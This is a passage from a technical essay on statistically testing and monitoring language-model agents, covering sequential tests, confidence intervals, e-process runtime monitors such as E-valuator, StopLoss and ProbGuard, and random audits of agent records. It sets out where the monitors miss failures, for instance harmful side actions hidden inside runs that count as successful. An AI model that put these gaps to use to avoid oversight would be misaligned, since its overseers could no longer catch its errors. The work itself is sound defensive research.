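She accepts the agent if Λ falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) or lower, rejects it if Λ rises to ln((1 − β)/α) or higher, and otherwise runs it again.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applies the test to language-model agents. One example there uses an acceptable failure rate of 10%, an unacceptable rate of 20%, α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. Each failure then adds 0.693 to Λ and each success subtracts 0.118. The overseer accepts at −2.25 and rejects at 2.89. Suppose a customer-support agent sends its 6th and 15th tickets to the wrong department:

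| Runs | Result | Λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | All correct | −0.59 |
| 6 | Wrong | 0.10 |
| 7 to 14 | All correct | −0.84 |
| 15 | Wrong | −0.14 |
| 16 to 33 | All correct | −2.26 |

The test accepts the agent after run 33. It would have accepted the agent after 20 runs with no failures, and would have rejected it if the first five runs had failed.

This test takes about 54 runs on average by Wald's formulas, whether the true failure rate is 10% or 20%. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from the formulas.) A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 100. The sequential test is slowest when the true rate lies inside the indifference region. It takes about 80 runs on average near 15%, and an unlucky sequence can take far longer.

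The two stopping lines are approximations. They guarantee only that the real error rates are at most α/(1 − β) and β/(1 − α), here 5.6% and 10.5%, and that their sum is at most α + β. In practice the error rates are often smaller. Legay and Delahaye cite a simulation in which a test with nominal error rates of 20% and 10% had actual rates of about 17.5% and 8.2%.

The invoicing company might sensibly choose p₀ = 0.1%, p₁ = 1% and error rates of 5% each. The test accepts the agent after 326 clean runs, only 27 more than the zero-failure test, and it rejects a good agent about 5% of the time instead of 26%. One failure raises the number of clean runs required by 254, and two failures in the first 185 runs end the test with a rejection.

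Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in trials with five models. That is more than the formulas suggest for an agent near either rate, but about right for agents that almost never fail, because 20 runs without a failure then replace 100. The trials cost only $227 for 7,605 runs, but Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 per run for complex agents on frontier models. At that price, testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Even with a 78% saving, the developer would pay at least $5,500 for testing each time they change the agent.

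Testing many scenarios also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 50 independent scenarios each have a 5% false alarm rate, an acceptable agent has a 92% chance of failing at least one. Bhardwaj's remedy is the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each scenario so that the chance of any false alarm stays at 5%.

### Intervals and stopping rules that claim too much

Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if its 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. This guarantee is weaker than the soundness of a proof, but many common methods don't meet it.

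The textbook 95% interval for a failure rate is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), where p̂ is the fraction of k sampled runs that failed. This interval is unreliable when failures are rare. If an agent fails 1% of the time, 50 runs have a 60% chance of containing no failure. The formula then gives an interval from 0 to 0, so in this example it misses the true rate about 60% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

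The Wilson interval, which AgentAssay uses for its verdicts, is much better, but it reaches its stated confidence only on average across possible failure rates. Suppose an agent fails in 0.17% of runs and the overseer samples 100. A single failure puts the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval at 0.177%, just above the true rate. At least one failure occurs 16% of the time, so the interval misses the true rate about three times as often as it should, each time making the agent look worse than it is.

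The Chow-Robbins stopping rule recalculates the textbook confidence interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough. The interval's coverage matches the stated confidence level only in the limit as the required width approaches zero. When failures are rare, the first run usually succeeds. The textbook interval then has zero width, so the rule stops after one run unless someone sets a minimum number of runs.

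Replacing the textbook interval with Clopper-Pearson doesn't fix a rule that stops sampling once the interval is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the estimate, so the rule tends to stop when the estimate happens to be extreme. Among the tools that Budde and colleagues surveyed, ten chose their own number of runs when estimating a probability, and only two of those used a provably sound method by default.

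The simplest fix is to calculate the number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson worst case and complete all of them. A two-step version needs fewer runs. The overseer allots part of the error allowance to a rough first estimate, then uses that estimate to calculate how many more runs she needs. For example, if 10 of the first 1,000 runs fail, she can be fairly sure that the rate is below about 2%. Roughly 1,000 fresh runs would then give an estimate within 0.01, for a total of about 2,000 runs instead of 9,701.

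Another repair raises the confidence level of every interim interval to keep the overall error within δ, but the right level becomes very hard to calculate after a few hundred runs. Wald's test is sound if the overseer can tolerate wrong answers from the test inside the indifference region. Other methods are designed to stay valid even when the overseer checks the results after every run.

### A simulation with one language-model agent

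In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (July 2026) used statistical model checking to find out how a language model changes a social simulation. They started from Thomas Schelling's segregation model, in which agents on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. They changed one agent so that it used a small language model, Qwen3.5 4B, to classify its neighbours from short written descriptions, and left the other agents unchanged.

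The tool estimated the share of satisfied agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals at most 0.1 wide. It stopped after 20 simulations of each version. The original model took about 2 seconds in total, and the modified one took 8,917 seconds because each of its simulations called the language model 61 times at about 7.3 seconds per call. Statistical tests found no difference between the two versions.

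That result is weak evidence about the language model's reliability. The grid held about 320 agents, so one agent's wrong answer directly changes the share of satisfied agents by about 0.3 percentage points, far less than the width of the intervals. The tool, MultiVeStA, also uses the Chow-Robbins rule by default, so the stated confidence isn't guaranteed.

The number of simulations is also unusually small, because an average over 320 agents varies little from one simulation to the next. A yes-or-no property varies much more, and estimating its probability with an equally narrow interval could take about 400 simulations with the Clopper-Pearson method, or two days at the same speed. The runs are independent, so several machines could run them in parallel.

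Before the main experiment, Blando and colleagues tested four model sizes on the classification task. The two smallest sometimes gave wrong answers or got stuck and never finished. An overseer has to decide beforehand how to count unfinished runs, because if she leaves them out, the failure rate covers only the runs that finished.

### Learning a Markov chain from runs

The methods so far give one failure rate for all runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use sampled runs to predict whether a particular run is heading for a violation. Their monitor, also called ProbGuard, learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The method has four steps:

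1. Choose a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Each possible combination is a state.
2. Run the agent repeatedly, translate each trajectory into a sequence of states, and count the moves between them.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities.
4. During a live run, calculate the probability of staying safe from the current state onwards. Intervene if it is below a threshold θ.

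The probability of moving from state i to state j is

(nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of next states that the rules of the domain allow. The added 1 prevents the model from treating a possible move as impossible just because it never occurred in the sample. In an example that Wang and colleagues give, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, robot in kitchen". If three next states are allowed, the estimate is 32/187, or 17.1%, and an allowed move that nobody observed gets 0.5%.

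A small invented chain illustrates the prediction. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. At each step it turns the stove off with probability 0.2, which ends the danger, leaves the kitchen with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays. Once outside, it either comes back or stays away too long, with equal probability. Let h be the risk of a violation from inside the kitchen and r the risk from outside. Then

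h = 0.1r + 0.7h and r = 0.5h + 0.5,

which gives h = 0.2 and r = 0.6. The chance of staying safe is 80% in the kitchen and 40% outside, so a monitor with θ = 0.7 would step in when the robot leaves the room, before it has broken any rule.

Because the chain doesn't change during use, ProbGuard can calculate these probabilities in advance and look them up. This reduced the time per decision from about 430 milliseconds to less than 50, even with 32 states.

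Once the agent has visited every state often enough, the chance of staying safe in the learned chain is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to be within ε of the chance in the true chain. The number of visits required grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in single moves distort the long-run prediction. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. They used 30 runs per task, so their experiments don't have this guarantee. Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 is large for a threshold of 0.9, because a true probability of 0.8 could be estimated as 0.9.

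The household experiments tested two interventions on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the prompt so that the agent could reconsider.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
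| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevents 38 unsafe outcomes per hundred runs but loses 49 completed tasks. A warning at the same threshold prevents 27 and loses 12. Warnings therefore seem better for tasks where mistakes do little harm, although one run in seven still ended badly with them.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor predicted the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warnings came at θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.5 the false alarm rate was 75%. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms in six kinds of safe scenario, but three of the seven warnings preceded the violation by less than a second, one of them by 0.01 seconds.

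### What the numbers assume

All the sample-size formulas assume independent runs. Suppose an overseer tests 30 tasks ten times each, and whether the agent fails depends only on the task. The 300 runs then contain only 30 independent results, and if none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. Fixing the random seed, as Gross and colleagues did to make their proofs possible, is even worse for sampling, because repeating a task then produces the same run. An overseer therefore usually learns more from a new task than from repeating an old one.

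The agent must also stay the same. Bhardwaj describes a ticket-routing agent whose accuracy falls from 93% on Monday to 71% on Wednesday because the provider updated the model without notice. If an update arrives after 250 of 299 clean runs, only the last 49 apply to the new version, and they bound its failure rate at 5.9%. Bhardwaj suggests saving runs by starting each new test from the results of earlier ones, but the error rates hold only if the agent has hardly changed, and the test is meant to check whether it has.

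Comparing an agent's behavior across runs may reveal an update sooner than counting failures. AgentAssay summarizes each run as a "fingerprint" of features such as which tools the agent used. In Bhardwaj's experiments, comparing fingerprints detected 86% of changes when a pass-or-fail test detected none. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to start counting failures again, though the agent may not have become worse.

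A third assumption is that the test environment resembles real use. ProbGuard samples its inputs uniformly unless the user supplies a more realistic distribution, and rare but dangerous requests might hardly appear in such a sample. Some situations have no fixed distribution. Legay and Delahaye warn that the method doesn't work for systems in which some choices are not random, and an attacker's choice of inputs is not random.

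The check applied to each run also has to be correct. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was when a drug trial reports "no adverse effects". If a check catches a share s of bad runs and raises no false alarms, n clean results put an upper bound of about 3/(sn) on the true failure rate. With 300 clean results, the bound is 1% for a check that catches every bad run, 1.1% for one that catches 90% of them, and 2% for one that catches half. Estimating s is a separate problem when the check is a language-model judge.

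Learned Markov chains also depend on the choice of states. Suppose the invoicing agent's states record whether a supplier is approved, but not whether the agent has already paid the invoice. One in ten runs that reach "supplier approved, payment ready" is about to pay an invoice a second time, and the rest are safe. The chain gives all ten a 90% chance of staying safe, so a monitor with θ = 0.7 never intervenes. Sampling more runs would make the 90% estimate more precise, but wouldn't separate the bad run from the others. Wang and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error. Counting violations over whole runs avoids the problem because it requires no assumption about what the agent's next step depends on.

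## Judging an agent while it is still running

A failure rate from complete runs measures how often an agent goes wrong, but by the end of a bad run the agent may already have caused harm, such as by sending a mistaken payment. To stop a run earlier, an overseer needs a verifier that scores each action as it happens and a rule for deciding when the scores are bad enough to stop.

### Why checking after every action raises false alarms

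A rule that stops a run at its first bad score will stop many good runs, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each check, as it does with each test scenario. If a judge gives a bad score to 5% of good actions, independently of each other, the rule stops 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of good runs of 20 actions. For the invoicing company, that is about 3,200 false alarms a day, 32 times the number of trajectories it can check thoroughly.

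Scientists make the same mistake when they keep collecting data until a result looks significant. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about it to 1940 and cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to a version of it. The mistake also affects the monitoring of AI systems. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways of detecting that a language-model judge has changed. A standard test, repeated as new data came in, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams where the judge had not changed in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous monitoring did so on at most 3%.

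One fix is to require stronger evidence from each check, as in a test of many scenarios. With 20 actions and a 5% allowance for false alarms, each check may wrongly flag only 0.25% of good actions. But the overseer has to know the length of the run in advance, and an action raises an alarm only if it looks very bad on its own, so three moderately suspicious actions in a row never add up to one.

### Betting against a good run

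A better method accumulates evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The overseer starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the run is good. Before each action, she chooses how much each possible verdict from the judge will pay. The odds must be fair or worse, so if the run is good, she can't expect to make money. She puts all her winnings into the next bet and never goes into debt. If she gets rich anyway, the run is probably not good.

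Her money over time is an e-process. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) defines an e-process as a sequence of non-negative values whose expected value whenever one stops is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The decision to stop may depend on everything seen so far, but not on the future.

This gives a limit on false alarms. Suppose the overseer stops when her money reaches 1/α. If a good run had more than an α chance of getting there, her expected money would be more than α × 1/α = 1, which fair odds rule out. So

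P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

for a good run of any length. This is Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's work on probability in the 1930s. For a false alarm rate of at most 5%, she raises the alarm at $20.

For example, suppose a judge marks each action "fine" or "suspicious", and marks 10% of actions suspicious in good runs and 40% in bad ones. The best bet pays out the ratio of the two probabilities, so a suspicious action multiplies the money by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a fine one by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The odds are fair because the expected factor in a good run is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1.

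| Action | Verdict | Factor | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine | 0.67 | $0.67 |
| 2 | Suspicious | 4 | $2.67 |
| 3 | Suspicious | 4 | $10.67 |
| 4 | Fine | 0.67 | $7.11 |
| 5 | Suspicious | 4 | $28.44 |

The alarm comes after the fifth action. If verdicts are independent, this rule stops 87% of bad runs and 2.4% of good ones within 20 actions. Stopping at the first suspicious action would stop nearly every bad run, but also 88% of good ones.

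The actual 2.4% is well below the 5% limit because Ville's inequality allows for runs of any length. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that when the maximum run length is known, a threshold below 1/α can keep the same limit and catch more bad runs.

The overseer has to multiply the payoffs together. Each payoff in the table is a fair bet by itself, but if she looked only at the latest one, she could wait for the first suspicious action and collect $4. She would almost always get the $4 in a long run, even if the run was good.

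The money in this example is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, before taking logarithms. Wald's test judges an agent from complete runs, whereas here each observation is one action and the verdict concerns one run. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, Wald's approximate upper threshold is 0.9/0.05 = 18, while the guaranteed threshold is 20. The theory of e-processes also covers hypotheses with no simple likelihood ratio, and it yields confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid under continuous monitoring.

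The false alarm limit depends only on the 10% figure for good runs. If the 40% figure for bad runs is wrong, the overseer catches fewer bad runs, but the limit still holds.

This bet assumes that a bad run looks bad throughout. If an agent's first 12 actions look fine, the money falls to less than one cent, and reaching $20 then takes six suspicious actions in a row. By that point, a harmful payment at action 13 would already have gone through.

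### E-valuator

A real judge's scores are rarely independent, and nobody knows their exact probabilities in good and bad runs. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, estimate the ratio from past runs instead. Their method works with any verifier that gives a score after each action:

1. Collect runs whose outcome is known, with the verifier's scores, and split them into two sets.
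2. On the first set, train a separate classifier for each step. From all the scores so far, it estimates the probability g that the run will succeed.
3. Turn g into a ratio, M = ((1 − g)/g) × (π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of runs that succeed.
4. On the second set, take only the successful runs and record the highest M that each one reached. Use these maxima to set the alarm threshold.
5. In a live run, raise the alarm as soon as M exceeds the threshold.

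By Bayes' rule, M estimates how many times more likely the scores are in a failing run than in a successful one. If 80% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this run a 50% chance of success, M is 1 × 4 = 4. If the classifier gives it a 20% chance, M is 4 × 4 = 16.

With the exact ratio, the threshold could be 1/α, but an estimated ratio may not be a fair bet. The fourth step corrects for this by using the highest M from each successful run. A successful run triggers a false alarm exactly when its highest M crosses the threshold, so these maxima show how often a given threshold would cause false alarms. This calibration would control false alarms for any score, even a poor one; the ratio is used to catch failing runs sooner.

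The guarantee has two parts: with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, the false alarm rate is at most α. It needs at least

n ≥ ln δ/ln(1 − α)

successful runs in the second set. For α = δ = 0.05 this is 58.4, so the overseer needs 59, and the threshold is then the highest of the 59 maxima. With 58 runs the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. With 93 she can use the second highest.

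The overall false alarm rate, including the chance of an unlucky calibration set, could be as high as α + δ, or 10%. To keep it to 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would set α = 0.045 and δ = 0.005, which requires 116 successful runs. They found that a few hundred labelled runs in total were enough for good results, and the invoicing company would take about three days to check that many.

The experiments covered three datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three of general or medical questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were two tool-using systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and the model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. E-valuator kept to its false alarm limit on all six datasets. It also caught at least as many failing runs as any other method that kept to the limit. These are the results for HotpotQA with a limit of 40%:

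| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, with a randomised form of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, with a threshold calibrated as in E-valuator | 12% | 36% |

A fourth baseline recalibrated the verifier's scores before applying the simple rule, and it also exceeded its limits.

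Stopping early saved tokens but also lost correct answers. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so it used only about 2% fewer tokens per correct answer. The best result Sadhuka and colleagues report is 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens, or 11% fewer tokens per correct answer. The other methods did worse, needing more than 98% of the tokens on MATH for a similar accuracy.

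*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) independently compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the raw score, and its results were less favourable to E-valuator. On mathematics problems, the simple threshold caught nearly as many wrong solutions and did so earlier, after about half the steps. The version of E-valuator that uses 1/α without calibration exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on one of the two models. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the simple threshold much weaker, and a better verifier in the later tests may explain the difference. An overseer with a good verifier should probably try the simple threshold first.

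The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of statistical method. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra compute to measure. At a false alarm limit of 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

### Silence does not certify a run

By default, E-valuator guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the same guarantee. In the HotpotQA test, 22% of failing runs finished without an alarm, even with a very loose limit on false alarms.

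A low value of M is not necessarily evidence that the run is good. Chugg and colleagues point out that a gambler who never bets makes no money, however false the hypothesis is.

These experiments also count a run as successful if its final answer is correct, so an agent that pays an invoice correctly but copies the customer database along the way would count as successful. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest using the method to detect harmful runs, which would require labels for harm instead of task failure. When Schirmer and colleagues tested calibrated monitors on harmful conversations, the monitors caught nearly all cases with a verifier trained for that dataset, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose one.

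To limit misses, the overseer can swap the hypotheses. She assumes the run is bad, bets against that assumption, and clears the run only when her money reaches 1/α. In the earlier example, each fine action multiplies her money by 1.5 and each suspicious one divides it by 4. Eight fine actions at the start bring it to $25.63, which clears the run at the 5% level. At most 5% of bad runs would ever be cleared.

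This guarantee depends on the 40% figure, which describes bad runs, so the overseer can only learn it from failures that someone has found and labelled. With E-valuator's calibration, she needs 59 failed runs instead of 59 successful ones. If 1% of the company's trajectories are bad, she would have to thoroughly check about 5,900 random trajectories to find 59 bad ones, which would use the whole budget for 59 days. If 0.1% are bad, it would take more than a year and a half. She could plant failures instead, but the guarantee would then cover only failures that resemble the planted ones.

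Schirmer and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer failures. They choose the least strict threshold for which

(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of labelled bad runs. This keeps the miss rate at or below ε on average over possible calibration sets, though a particular set may do worse. For ε = 5%, 19 bad runs are enough if the threshold catches them all. In their tests the miss rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms, especially for the model that was usually right.

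### When stopping early costs more than it saves

A monitor that reads every step can use more compute than it saves. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this for coding agents. Its monitor averages the scores of five small language models, of about 7 billion parameters each, trained to predict from the last three steps whether a run will fail. It checks at step 5 and every third step after that. The threshold for stopping a run is set from the highest scores of successful runs, as in E-valuator, with the aim of stopping at most 5% of successful runs.

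Let g be the share of the agent's running cost that early stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. The cost per solved task changes by a factor of

(1 − g + m)/(1 − r),

so monitoring pays only if g is greater than m + r.

Liang and colleagues replayed complete runs from two benchmarks of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. They compared StopLoss with large models acting as judges on the same steps. The table gives one judge for each setting:

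| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | +116.8% | 91.8% | 20.2% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | +34.7% | 95.7% | 32.3% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
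| | GPT-5.6 Sol | +59.3% | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | −26.5% | 95.3% | 31.1% |

In the first setting, monitoring with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 total cost of the runs themselves. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor of failure in the study, but on Verified it saved 16.0% of the running cost and added 44.9% in monitoring. It also stopped 4.3% of the successful runs, so the factor was (1 − 0.160 + 0.449)/(1 − 0.043) = 1.35. StopLoss was cheap everywhere, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified it stopped no runs, so it added a small cost and saved nothing.

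StopLoss did worst with GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro, where it stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded, far above the 5% target. The agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144. The cost per solved task still fell by 24%, because the formula counts a lost solution only at the average cost of computing one. If a person had to do the other 40 tasks, the saving would probably disappear.

The threshold had stopped only 1% of successful runs on Verified. A shift in the scores probably caused more of the added false alarms on Pro than longer runs did. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs gave the threshold more chances to raise a false alarm, but the median successful run took 16 steps instead of 13, which adds only one check. The calibration runs came from a third benchmark, and the 5% target was never guaranteed for runs of a different kind. E-valuator has the same weakness, since its proof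 assumes that new successful runs resemble the old ones.

### Learning rules for when to intervene

StopLoss gives a score without a reason. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns rules that a person can read, then bets on how often they fire. A rule combines simple conditions, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed". The monitor fires at a step if at least one rule holds.

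A single firing means little, because successful agents also repeat themselves and hit errors. The monitor therefore multiplies its evidence at each step by

e^(λX)/(1 − p + pe^λ),

where X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 otherwise, p is a reference firing rate and λ is the size of the bet. It intervenes when the product reaches 1/α. The evidence grows only if the monitor fires more often than the reference rate would suggest.

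Chen and colleagues tried this on 300 coding tasks with Ministral 3 8B, a small model that solved fewer than one in five. A language model helped propose 5,356 conditions, and a search on 180 runs selected seven rules built from ten of those conditions. With a reference rate of 0.78, λ of 0.328 and α of 0.01, each firing multiplies the evidence by only 1.066, so the monitor can't intervene before step 73 even if it fires at every step. That delay may be acceptable for a coding agent that is wasting tokens, but it is much too long for an agent that sends payments.

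On the other 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones. This saved 34% of the tokens and reduced the tokens used per solved task by about 24%.

The false alarm rate was 13.6% (3 out of 22). It can exceed the α of 1% because α limits only the errors that come from betting. The guaranteed bound adds to α the chance that a successful run fires the rules more often than expected from the training runs, and the search allowed up to 10% of successful training runs to do so. The sample is also small, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 3% to 35%.

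The method learns its rules and calibrates them on the same runs, which helps when labelled runs are scarce. To do this, it assumes that leaving out one training run would rarely change the monitor's behaviour much. It also assumes that future successful runs resemble past successful ones, and likewise for failing runs. A computer has checked the proofs, but this doesn't show that either assumption holds for a particular agent.

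### What a finer score adds

Even a perfectly calibrated score does not guarantee a low false alarm rate. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example with an agent that nearly always fails. Of 100,000 runs, 99,000 get a score of 0.005 and 1,000 get 0.5. The scores are accurate: 495 runs in the first group succeed, and 500 in the second. If an overseer who wants at most 1% false alarms stops every run that scores below 0.01, she stops 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half. This happens because the score gives the chance that a run with that score will succeed, while the false alarm rate is the share of all successful runs that are stopped, which also depends on how common each score is.

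A monitor that ranks runs well may still not raise useful alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier tests in which one such monitor's first alerts were not usable at a low false alarm rate.

More precise scores can still help. A judge that rates runs from 1 to 5 normally reports the single most likely number. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all five numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. A run with a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4 then scores 4.6, and a run with probabilities of 90% and 10% scores 4.9. Under the usual method, both would score 5.

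One test measured how often a judge scored a successful coding run above a failed one for the same task. Increasing the number of score levels to 20 raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%, and combining three separate criteria gave 78.3%. The ordinary judge gave equal scores in 27% of comparisons, and averaging removed all these ties.

The finer score broke some ties in favor of the failed run. In one pair of runs, evaluated 100 times, the ordinary judge preferred the correct run 12 times, tied 88 times, and never preferred the failed run. The finer score preferred the correct run 77 times and the failed run 23 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's 88 ties by coin toss would have given fewer correct choices, about 56.

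Kwok and colleagues note that extra score levels give the judge no new information about the run, and that repeated evaluations reduce random variation but not bias. If a judge fails to detect that a new payee is fraudulent, running it 16 times will mostly repeat the mistake and use 16 times the compute. A finer score can help E-valuator or a calibrated threshold catch more bad runs, but the guarantee still comes from the labelled runs used for calibration.

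Kwok and colleagues also propose using the score to measure progress during a run. They measured how consistently it rose with the step number, where 1 means it rose at every step. The average was 0.848 for successful runs and 0.769 for failed ones. A rising score is weak evidence that a run is going well, because the score usually rises in failed runs too.

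## Random audits of agent records

By the end of a day, the invoicing company has 5,000 completed trajectories and enough compute to check 100 of them thoroughly. If it picks those 100 at random, it can use the results to estimate how much went wrong across all 5,000, including the 4,900 that nobody reads. It would need to make different choices if it wanted to catch as many bad trajectories as possible.

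### Why a random sample covers unread records

If 150 of the 5,000 trajectories are bad, a random sample of 100 has only a 4.6% chance of missing all of them. So if all 100 pass, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 150 of the 5,000 are bad, which is close to the zero-failure bound for independent runs. This argument requires bad trajectories to be as likely to be selected as good ones, so it fails if the company checks the first 100 of the day or the 100 shortest, because bad trajectories may come late or run long.

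The audit relies only on the randomness of the company's draw, so a claim about these 5,000 trajectories holds even if the runs affected one another or the provider updated the model at noon. Extending the claim to tomorrow's trajectories would again require independent runs and an unchanged agent.

If a share p of N records is bad and the company checks n of them, the standard error of its estimate (the typical size of the error) is

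√(p(1 − p)(1/n − 1/N)).

With p = 2.9% and n = 100, the standard error is 1.66 percentage points when there are 5,000 records in total and 1.68 when there are 500,000. Precision depends on how many records the company checks and very little on their share of the total.

### Uniform, stratified and loss-proportional sampling

Uniform sampling gives every record the same chance. Stratified sampling first divides the records into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The estimate weights each stratum's result by its size:

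p̂ = Σ (N_h/N) p̂_h,

where N_h is the number of records in stratum h and p̂_h is the share of its sampled records that are bad.

Suppose 500 of the company's 5,000 trajectories include a payment to a new account, and 20% of those are bad, compared with 1% of the other 4,500. That makes 145 bad trajectories, or 2.9% of the total. The company can split its 100 checks between the two strata in proportion to their size, or it can use Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's share proportional to N_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), where N_h is the stratum's size and p_h is the fraction of its trajectories that are bad. Neyman allocation gives more checks to strata where results vary more.

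| Design | New accounts | All others | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 10 | about 90 | 1.66 points |
| Stratified, by size | 10 | 90 | 1.56 points |
| Stratified, Neyman | 31 | 69 | 1.28 points |

A uniform sample would need about 167 checks to match the last row. But Neyman allocation depends on the rates the company is trying to measure, so in practice the company has to guess them.

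A judge's scores can supply both the strata and the guess. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on chat responses and answers to questions. People had already labelled every item, so the estimates could be compared with the true average. The researchers sorted the items into ten bins by score and sampled each bin in proportion to its size. On the preference data, samples of the same size drawn without bins had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher.

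Sampling in proportion to size is a safer default than setting unequal quotas, unless the company has good data on where results vary. When Liu and colleagues set unequal quotas from the judge's confidence, the effect on squared error across 19 question-answering systems ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge's confidence was almost total for its highest-scoring bin, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to 5, even though 23% of the answers in it lacked support from the evidence they cited.

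Neither design is ideal for estimating money lost, because a few large payments can account for most of the loss. Financial auditors often draw transactions with probability proportional to their value instead. Let wᵢ be record i's share of all the money at stake and fᵢ the fraction of that record's money that was lost. The overall fraction lost is Σ wᵢfᵢ. If each draw picks record i with probability wᵢ, the average fᵢ of the drawn records is an unbiased estimate of this sum.

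In the running example, irreversible actions put $50 million at stake each day and all other actions put $19.8 million. A uniform sample of 100 actions would include about one irreversible action, while a loss-proportional sample would include about 72. The loss-proportional sample is much better for estimating losses but worse for estimating the share of actions that are bad, since it contains few ordinary actions.

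Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) show in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* that the ideal sampling probabilities are proportional to the actual losses, wᵢfᵢ, which the auditor doesn't know. An AI system's predictions can be used in place of fᵢ if their relative error has a known limit. Otherwise, Shekhar and colleagues sample by value and use the predictions only to correct the estimate. In their simulations, sampling by value beat uniform sampling in all four set-ups, with the largest advantage when a few transactions held most of the money.

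### Weighting by audit probability

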